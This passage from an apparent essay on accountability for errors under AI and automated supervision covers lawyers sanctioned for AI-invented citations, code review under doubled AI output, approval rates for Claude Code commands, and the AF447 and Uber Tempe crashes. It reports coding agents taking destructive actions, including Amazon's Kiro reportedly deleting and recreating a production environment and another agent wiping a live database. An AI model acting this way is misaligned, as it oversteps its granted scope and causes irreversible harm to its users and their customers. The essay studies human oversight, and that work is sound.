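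The second lawyer to sign the motion did not read the cited cases, unlike the second reader in the Swedish mammography trial, who also looked at the image. The second signature may still have made the motion look more trustworthy.

The New York lawyer fired the clerk and argued that she herself had not known about the AI. Judge Kearney rejected this defence because the lawyer would have found the errors by reading the document, and he called the firing "a misallocation of responsibility". He ordered her to pay $4,000 from her own pocket. Local counsel had also broken Rule 11, but he had accepted responsibility, taken a course and changed how he reviewed filings. The judge only required him to send the ruling to a local lawyers' association as a lesson to others.

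A federal magistrate judge in Delaware reached a similar result in November 2026. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, three lawyers had broken professional rules, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. In both rulings, the judge found local counsel at fault but did not fine him. This gives lawyers a reason to admit their errors, but it also weakens the deterrent against signing a brief without reading it.

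Judges disagree about how to divide responsibility between the lawyer who drafts a brief and those who sign it. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who had signed one side's filings had broken Rule 11. It sanctioned four of them in proportion to their roles and did not sanction the fifth. Kearney describes a Wyoming case in which the drafter was fined $3,000 and removed from the case, while two supervising lawyers paid $1,000 each. In a California case, the drafter paid $3,000, but the co-counsel who had skipped their usual check of her work paid $10,000.

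Law firms can be liable too. Will's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) notes that the Delaware Court of Chancery's version of Rule 11 holds a firm jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances. The judge ordered the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to describe its AI policies and training. She eventually fined the lawyer who had signed the brief but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

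*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) says that lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the AI search tool he used. He had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Few lawyers had more reason to know about the deficit, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation for these cases.

### What the counts leave out

Nobody knows how often lawyers who use AI file false citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It held several hundred entries by the autumn of 2025, many about people who had represented themselves. Scarcella wrote in September 2026 that dozens of lawyers had been sanctioned for invented citations or misquoted law.

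Calculating an error rate from such a count requires the total number of filings prepared with AI, which courts do not record. A thousand bad filings would be 10% of 10,000 but 0.1% of a million. A rising count could mean that lawyers are getting more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges are getting better at spotting the errors.

The count also leaves out errors that nobody notices. In the Lifetime Well case, the opposing lawyers flagged one false quotation, while the court identified eight defective citations. In a Georgia murder case, the trial judge apparently missed false citations. *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (Volokh, 2026) quotes the state's chief justice as finding at least five nonexistent cases in the order denying the defendant a new trial. Opposing lawyers may not catch errors if they have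 the same habits. Cole links to a case in which a judge learned that lawyers on both sides had used AI, cancelled the trial and removed them all.

In 2024, a Stanford team led by Varun Magesh and Faiz Surani put about 200 legal questions to AI research tools that draw on databases of real law. Lexis+ AI gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support its answer, about 17% of the time. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so about 33% of the time, and GPT-4, without a legal database, 43%. These tools have changed since, and current rates may be much lower.

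Recent sanctions cases have nevertheless involved specialist tools. The clerk in the Lifetime Well case named Lexis+ AI and another LexisNexis product, Protégé, as her main research tools, although the ruling does not establish which program produced each error. In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a federal district judge in Connecticut traced several fabricated citations to Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool.

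### The cost of checking

These errors are not equally easy to find.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Mata v. Avianca | Looking up its name |
| The case is real but the quotation is not | The first brief in Leiske v. Kidd | Searching the opinion for the words |
| The case is real but the description is false | The corrected brief in Leiske v. Kidd | Reading the opinion |
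| The testimony is invented | The New Mexico appeal | Searching or reading the transcript |

Suppose a brief cites 20 cases. At two minutes per case, confirming that the cases and quotations are real takes 40 minutes. At 20 minutes per case, reading the relevant parts of the opinions to check that the brief describes them correctly takes nearly seven hours. Tools that retrieve real decisions should make invented cases and quotations rarer, but they can still describe a decision wrongly. As these tools improve, more of the remaining errors will be wrong descriptions, which take longer to find.

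Lawyers have always had to read the cases they cite, but a lawyer who did her own research read a case in the course of finding it. With AI, she can have a finished argument before she has read anything, so reading feels like extra work and takes up much of the time the tool saved. This probably explains more of the lapses than ignorance does, though it explains skipped long checks better than skipped short ones. Someone who skips a check that takes only 40 minutes has decided that the risk is small or assumed that somebody else did it.

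Lawyers often blame time pressure. In the Lifetime Well case, the New York lawyer pointed out that she had only three business days, which included Halloween and Election Day. Kearney replied that the dispute had begun in July and that her firm had known about it for weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana (2025) answered a similar complaint by noting that it had found the nonexistent citation in less time than the lawyer had been given to write the brief. Lawyers may well be tempted to skip checks when a deadline is close, but in these cases checking was still possible.

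The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a lawyer who said he had no time for a brief, hired another lawyer through an online service to write it, and did not read the cases because he trusted her. In an ordinary office, such trust may be reasonable for many tasks. It becomes dangerous when the person given the work trusts a language model in the same way, because the senior lawyer may then be relying on the model without knowing it.

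Fluent text makes it easier to skip checking the citations. A badly written memo from a junior prompts a supervisor to look more closely, but an invented citation has plausible party names, a court and a date, like any other citation. Fluency explains why a lawyer who glances at a brief sees nothing wrong, but not why she relies on a glance when she knows the tool can invent cases.

Weak penalties may be part of the answer. Kearney found that fines from $1,000 to $10,000 were routine. At $300 an hour, the 40-minute check costs a lawyer $200 of her time, and the full reading about $2,000. The threat of a $4,000 fine would by itself justify the short check only if at least 5% of unchecked briefs led to a fine, and the full reading only if at least half did. Nobody knows the real chance of a fine. Lawyers can also lose their reputation, their clients or their licence, so they risk more than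 the fine. But a lawyer who has filed many unchecked briefs without trouble may come to think she risks very little.

### Courses, certificates and automatic checks

Courts often order training, which addresses a lack of knowledge. In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up clear procedures at her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). The procedures seem more promising than the course. *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper 'Supervision' of Generative AI Output* reports that Aarons told the New Mexico court he had recently completed courses on AI. If he took them before filing the brief, they did not help, but he may have taken them afterwards.

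Some judges want a separate certificate about AI. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court rules on AI, describes a Delaware order that requires parties to name the tool, identify the passages it helped draft and confirm that those passages are accurate. The confirmation adds little for a lawyer, whose signature already certifies the whole document, and a lawyer willing to sign a brief without reading it could do the same with the certificate. Identifying the passages is more useful, since it gives a supervisor or an opponent a reason to look at them. But the New York lawyer in the Lifetime Well case could not have identified them, because she did not know that her clerk had used AI.

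Automatic citation checks do not depend on anyone's diligence, at least if a court's electronic filing system runs them on every document. Software can look up a case and search it for a quotation in seconds, which would have stopped the Mata brief. It would have been less effective in Leiske v. Kidd, where the other side exposed false quotations and the lawyer then filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. The corrected brief still cited a real decision about using corporate funds for personal benefit to support an unrelated claim about fiduciaries' financial interests, and a check for real cases and exact quotations would not have caught that error.

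More ambitious software could use a language model to check whether each decision supports the sentence that cites it. It would catch some of these errors and make others, so the lawyer would have to supervise a second fallible tool. The New Mexico brief needed a different check, against the trial transcript. A simple search of the transcript for the names of the four invented witnesses would probably have exposed them.

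Judges are also imposing heavier sanctions. The Georgia Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor in the murder case from practising before it for six months, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer must pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

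It is unclear whether such penalties deter others. The lawyer in the Connecticut case about Descrybe.AI was sanctioned again in 2026. Law360's *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse* reports that the second judge ordered three hours of courses and a public account of what he had learned, but no fine. If he wrote the second brief before the first sanction, the repeat is not evidence that sanctions fail to deter.

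The harshest sanctions can punish the wrong person, the client instead of the lawyer. Mealey's *Judge Defaults Trademark Defendant For Counsel's Repeated Citations To Fake Cases* (2026) reports that a company lost by default because its lawyer kept filing false citations. In another case, described in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the court imposed a $15,500 penalty and permanently dismissed the claims. Most clients cannot check citations, although they do choose their lawyers, and a court may have to protect the other side from repeated abuse. A fine or suspension puts the pressure on the lawyer, who could have checked the citations.

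### Whether the lawyer alone should answer

A lawyer who signs a filing meets the conditions for effective supervision better than almost any other expert who works with AI. She can consult the original decision without relying on the tool and delete a citation, and she usually has days rather than seconds to do so. A lawyer who files invented citations is therefore not a moral crumple zone, because she had control over the filing but did not check it.

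Ignorance does little to excuse a lawyer. Aarons said that he had not understood the extent to which AI could invent facts, and that he had trusted ChatGPT because he had heard of doctors using AI for medical research. Cole reports that a justice replied that Aarons had either chosen to remain uninformed or taken a gamble. Either way, Aarons is to blame for an earlier choice, like the radiologist who skipped her training.

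The case for blaming others on the team is weaker. A new clerk who is given a research tool without training has less control over the outcome and may fairly expect a senior lawyer to review her work. Local counsel who gets a brief an hour before the deadline has little time to read it, though he can refuse to sign. Firms decide how much time and help their lawyers have, so a court that fines only the person who signed may not address the cause of the error.

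Few people argue that the developer should share the lawyer's blame, although many doctors want developers to share theirs. One reason is that the lawyer can prevent the harm so easily. Another is that sanctions under Rule 11 enforce duties to the court and apply to lawyers, firms and parties. A software company that takes no part in the case has not certified anything to the court. Developers of general chatbots also warn users that the output may be wrong, which weakens any claim against them.

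That argument is less convincing when a company sells lawyers a tool by promising reliable citations. LexisNexis once advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which encourages the trust that Rule 11 forbids. A lawyer who relied on such a promise would still have to answer to the court, but she might reasonably ask the company to repay some of her loss. The company can also test the tool on thousands of questions and block citations that match no real case, which she can't do.

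Punishing the lawyer does not compensate the client. The $5,000 penalty in the New Mexico case went to a general fund, not to the man whose appeal had to start again. He could sue his former lawyer for malpractice, but many American states let a convicted person win such a claim only after a court has overturned the conviction.

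## Programmers who approve code written by AI

In most software companies, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before the change joins the shared code. This review is the main point at which a person supervises what an AI has written. A lawyer usually has days to check the citations in one brief, but a code reviewer may now have twice as many changes to read each week as before, because AI agents let her colleagues write code much faster.

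### A company that ordered its output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within twelve months. The company reached this goal in the tenth month. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

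The company also had more developers, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI programs rose from about 19% to about 84%.

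For every 100 changes the company once handled, it now handled about 310. By these shares, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99. Reviewers as a group also wrote comments on more changes, about 65 instead of 39. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. She may have read some of those changes carefully and found nothing wrong.

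*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had on all changes in early 2024. Since comments fell on both kinds of change, reviewers were probably short of time for everything, though AI reviewers may also have made some human comments unnecessary.

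### A time budget for review

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to read other people's code and receives 20 changes of 35 lines each. Then the number of changes doubles, but her hours stay the same. The changes also get longer, as they did at the company, where the median size rose from 35 lines to 61.

| | Before | After, if she reads every change | After, if she reads as slowly as before |
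|---|---|---|---|
| Changes received per week | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Changes read | 20 | 40 | 11 |
| Minutes per change read | 30 | 15 | 52 |
| Seconds per line | 51 | 15 | 51 |

She can read every change but spend less than a third as long on each line as before, or she can read 11 changes properly and leave 29 unread. Reading them all to her old standard without help would take about 35 hours a week. These hours are invented, and an AI reviewer that explains a change or finds its simple mistakes could save her some time.

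He and colleagues could measure how long changes took to get through review, but not how long reviewers spent reading them. AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision than other changes of similar size by the same author. They did not go through more rounds of correction, which suggests that the extra time was spent waiting for attention. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of accepted changes that drew a written comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through this queue.

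### Which defects a reversion count misses

The company's software does not seem to have suddenly got worse. He and colleagues counted reversions, which are changes that undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something. Reversions fell slightly as a share of all changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

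But someone has to notice a defect before anyone can revert the change that caused it, and people were reading less of the code. A security hole could stay in the product for years without appearing in the count. A programmer who does notice a defect may repair it with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues warn that their measures also miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

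The researchers estimated that reversions per developer rose 1.4 times while all changes rose 1.8 times, so customers may have met more faults even though a smaller share of changes failed. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, faster than changes overall, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. The evidence therefore rules out a collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

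### How often people approve an agent's commands

Programmers also supervise agents while the agents work. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked its user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99%. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

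Even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so approval fatigue, as people often call this decline, explains only part of the problem. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers had refused six of the 116 it allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the check would have blocked.

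Users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of plans. Many may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they spotted a danger. Even so, users can understand a plan and have a reason to care about it, and approving plans interrupts them less often than approving every command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

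### The Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, one of Amazon's coding agents, had caused an outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up a service runs on.

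Amazon confirmed an interruption but disputed its size and cause. The company said it affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls".

Amazon argued that any other tool, or an engineer typing commands by hand, could have caused the same outage. The company said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* that its agent, Kiro, normally asks before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". AWS employees gave a compatible account in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, saying that an agent receives the same permissions as the person using it and that these engineers did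 not need a second person's approval.

This is a reasonable account of what made the outage possible. With narrower permissions, the same decision by Kiro would have done no harm, and engineers deleted things by accident before they had agents. But this does not show that an engineer working by hand would have been as likely to delete the environment. The permissions and the agent's decision can both be causes. The term "user error" also does not specify whether the mistake was made by the engineer who used the permissions or by whoever granted them.

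Some Amazon staff saw the outage as a failure of supervision. One senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervention, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Corey Quinn (2026), a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills, argues more broadly that Amazon laid off thousands of people, pressed the rest to use AI, and then blamed them for supervising it badly. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of staff to use Kiro each week. The published accounts don't show that the layoffs or the goal contributed to this outage. Quinn does not think Amazon's outages are unusually frequent or severe, and mainly objects that the company defends its tool more readily than its engineers.

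The newspaper also reported a second incident, which The Decoder says involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon denied that the incident affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

After the December outage, Amazon required peer review for access to production, the live systems customers use. This fits Amazon's diagnosis, since the rule limits what one engineer can do with any tool. Quinn replies that such reviews need the people Amazon has been laying off. If reviewers get no extra time, they may approve access requests as readily as Anthropic's testers approved commands.

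Separate outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Amazon said only one involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This time the company also blamed its own systems for letting a user's error have "broader impact than it should have". *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a reported plan to make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing such a rule, but *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company promised, in an internal note, "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

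### Tests, staged releases, permissions and reversal

Software teams can limit the harm from a bad change in ways that doctors and lawyers often cannot. The most familiar is an automated test, which runs the code and compares the result with the correct one. Once a team has written a test, it can run it on many more changes with little extra work. But a test covers only what its writer thought of, and an AI agent that has misunderstood a task can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

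*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) includes a harder case, described by David Loker, an executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. A quick review might have approved the code, which would have crashed the live database.

A team can also release a change in stages. If a service has a million customers and 1% of them get the new version first, a fault that the team notices quickly will reach 10,000 people instead of a million. This works for code that the team can install gradually, but it offers little protection when an agent directly deletes part of a live system.

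Limited permissions do protect against that. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026) describes an agent that Amazon's Kiro team uses to investigate alarms. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its actions. If the team required approval for the rest, an engineer would see about 31 requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to consider each one. Another option is a sandbox, which isolates an agent so that it cannot damage anything outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability the agent needs.

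Finally, programmers can often restore an earlier version of the code within minutes, whereas a doctor cannot undo a year's delay in finding a cancer. But deleted data is harder to restore than code, and nobody can recall a customer's data once it has leaked. Nolan reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose agent deleted a live database with years of course material, got it back only with help from AWS support.

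These supports make it reasonable to review some code lightly. If a change affects only the colour of a button and anyone can undo it, a careful human review may not be worth the time. That time is better spent on changes to payments, access rights or stored data.

### When the employer sets the volume

Suppose the reviewer in the time budget approves all 40 changes, and one of them takes down a service. She is to blame if the fault was obvious on a quick reading. But if she needed 52 minutes to find it and had 15, her employer did not give her the access to the facts that effective supervision requires, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone.

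She does have some control, since she can refuse to approve code she has not read, as local counsel can refuse to sign a brief. But when the company sets a target for accepted changes, her refusals cause her colleagues to miss it and the queue to grow, while the faults she prevents do not appear in anyone's figures. An employer who sets such a target without providing time for review has chosen to accept more unread code, even if no one wrote that decision down.

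He and his colleagues advise companies to write down targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and to list in advance which kinds of changes may go through without human review. The company would then be responsible for faults in the changes it chose not to review, and an engineer's approval would again mean that she had read the code.

Grigorev's case is simpler because he had set up the work himself. He let the agent plan and carry out the changes, and later wrote that he had "over-relied" on it and had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. He could have kept those checks, so his acceptance of blame seems fair. The Amazon engineer may have had less choice, depending on whether he knew how broad his permissions were and on who had set them.

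Outside bodies rarely decide how much blame a programmer bears. Most programmers have no licence to lose, and an employer is generally liable to outsiders for its employees' negligence at work, though contracts with customers often limit what it must pay. The company therefore usually divides the blame itself. Amazon made Kiro, deployed it, encouraged its use and judged what had gone wrong, so it had an interest in finding that the tool was not at fault.

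*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon has since revised its role guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses. This gives engineers a better reason to spend an hour reviewing a risky change, provided their managers allow them the time.

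## Pilots and test drivers who watch automated vehicles

While a programmer who approves a bad change can often reverse it, a person who watches an automated vehicle may have only seconds to take over, and a mistake can be fatal. Official investigators have reconstructed two such accidents in detail, the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and a collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian in 2018. A French court eventually convicted the airline and the aircraft's maker, but in the Uber case in Arizona, only the test driver faced charges.

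### Air France 447

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Its autopilot relied on Pitot probes, small tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air-accident investigators, finds that ice crystals probably blocked the probes over the Atlantic. The captain had left to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

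At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

The crew noticed the original fault almost at once. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, one copilot said "we've lost the speeds". The procedure for this fault relies on setting a suitable pitch and engine thrust until the readings return, but neither pilot called for it. The copilot at the controls had already begun to raise the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began to sound continuously. He increased thrust and kept pulling the nose up.

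The false airspeed readings lasted about a minute at most, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The stall warning also became misleading. The system discarded readings of the wings' angle whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. If the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. The captain returned just as the warning first stopped. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

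Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but neither had done so at high altitude or trained to fly by hand there. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they had known the stall warning was coming. The margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller at cruising altitude. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the cockpit display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot.

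The BEA describes the probe icing as "known but misunderstood". Airbus and Air France had already decided to fit a different model, and the first aircraft received it two days before the crash. But crews in earlier incidents had also failed to apply the procedure, and some had treated stall warnings as false alarms. The companies and regulators concentrated on the probes because they thought the procedure made a failure manageable, and they did not act on the evidence they had that pilots were not using it.

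### The French proceedings

The criminal case took 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, a higher panel sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the trial court found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the crash. Prosecutors appealed the acquittals, although they had asked the court to drop the charges.

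On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person who died. The companies had blamed pilot error, but the court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

*Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court's summary of the faults, lists four for Airbus. The company did not provide a message explaining the origin of the failure. It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure, although experts said the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It rated the failure as "major", when "hazardous" would have allowed the European regulator to order new training or ground the aircraft. It was also slow to inform airlines about the incidents. The court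 also found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and made too little use of their reports of icing in 2008 and 2009.

The court held that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. In France, that is enough to convict a company, but an individual who indirectly causes a death can be convicted only for a fault more serious than ordinary negligence.

The case on the missing message is weakest on causation, because the copilots named the problem within 11 seconds without a message and still did not use the procedure. A message might not have saved them. The finding on training is stronger, because the crew had trouble with manual flying and stalls at high altitude, which they had never practised. The word "solely" also needs care, because other people contributed to the crash, whatever their legal responsibility. The BEA lists the pilots' inputs among the events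 that led to the crash, but it also records that the European regulator reviewed earlier icing incidents and chose not to make new probes compulsory.

In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling as an essential step in recognising who was responsible. The ruling may not be final, because Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Airbus pointed out that the conviction contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the earlier decisions.

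### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself on a fixed test route. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera that faced Vasquez. The newsletter article *Blind Spot* adds details about the software.

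| Seconds before impact | The automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looks down |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her several times and restarts its tracking each time | Looks down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer round an object it treats as stationary | Looks down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent | Looks down |
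| About 1 | Holds back emergency braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alerts her that it is slowing down | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | Still in control at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it lost the record of her movement that would have shown her walking into the car's lane.

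The design of the brakes made this error more dangerous. When the system predicted a collision that it could no longer avoid, it relied on the operator to act instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Suppose a car travelling at 40 mph starts an emergency stop 1.2 seconds before impact, and its brakes take 0.3 seconds to work and then slow it by 7 metres per second every second. It would hit at a roughly estimated 22 mph instead of about 39, and most pedestrians survive a collision at 22 mph.

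The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had arranged for them to switch off whenever its software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced.

Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

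Uber had put two people in each test car until less than five months before the crash, Fortune (2019) reports. A new screen had made the monitoring task simpler, but the NTSB found that removing the second person increased the demands on the one who remained. It also removed a backup. If two operators each look away a tenth of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away only a hundredth of the time. In practice, each may rely on the other, as lawyers who sign the same brief sometimes do, but a colleague in the next seat would probably notice an operator watching a television programme.

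Uber could have noticed this too, because it recorded its operators on camera, but it rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, it restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's braking system available and changed its own software. Fortune reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. Uber therefore had several ways to prevent the death without relying on Vasquez.

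### Who answered for Herzberg's death

In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company had already reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

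Her sentence was mild, given that a person had died. But the state did not hold the company criminally responsible for any of the decisions that had left one distracted person with no reliable backup to prevent a crash. The NTSB's separation of a "probable cause" from "contributing" factors may encourage people to divide blame in the same way, although the agency states in its report that it does not assign fault or blame.

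### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), published between the crash and the indictment, offers an explanation for outcomes like this one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

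Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but engineers had designed the control room that misled them, and managers had tolerated problems with the plant's filters for weeks.

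Elish finds the same pattern in coverage of Air France 447. American headlines focused on the pilots' confusion, and the articles mentioned the faulty probes late. She gives several reasons why this happens to pilots in particular.

When a highly automated aircraft crashes, people readily assume that the pilot must have defeated its protections. One reason is that manufacturers and journalists have long presented automation as better than the people who use it. In 1986, for example, a newspaper promised that the Airbus A320 would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

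American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly," Elish writes. Certification reinforces this, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required amount of time to take over, even if people are known to cope badly with sudden handovers. Regulators certify the software but not the combination of software and pilot, so if the software did what its certificate required, any failure is treated as the pilot's.

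Elish acknowledges limits to her argument. She accepts that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer, and she writes more about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, than about legal liability. Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that anything had gone wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Blame fell on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before investigators have explained it, when an operator was visibly in a position to act.

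The Tempe crash fits this description. Within about a week, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might be charged. Air France 447 has come to fit it less well. Headlines in 2012 blamed the pilots, but the court convicted the companies in 2026. The pilots had died, so prosecutors could not choose between charging them and charging their employer.

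### How potential jurors assign fault

A few headlines cannot show that people in general blame operators too much, because journalists may have chosen them for other reasons. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022), Joseph Avery tested the idea in experiments with people eligible for jury service, as other researchers have done with mock juries and doctors. Avery used two situations, an accident in a partly self-driving car and a bail decision made with the help of a racially biased algorithm. In both, a machine handed control to a person and harm followed.

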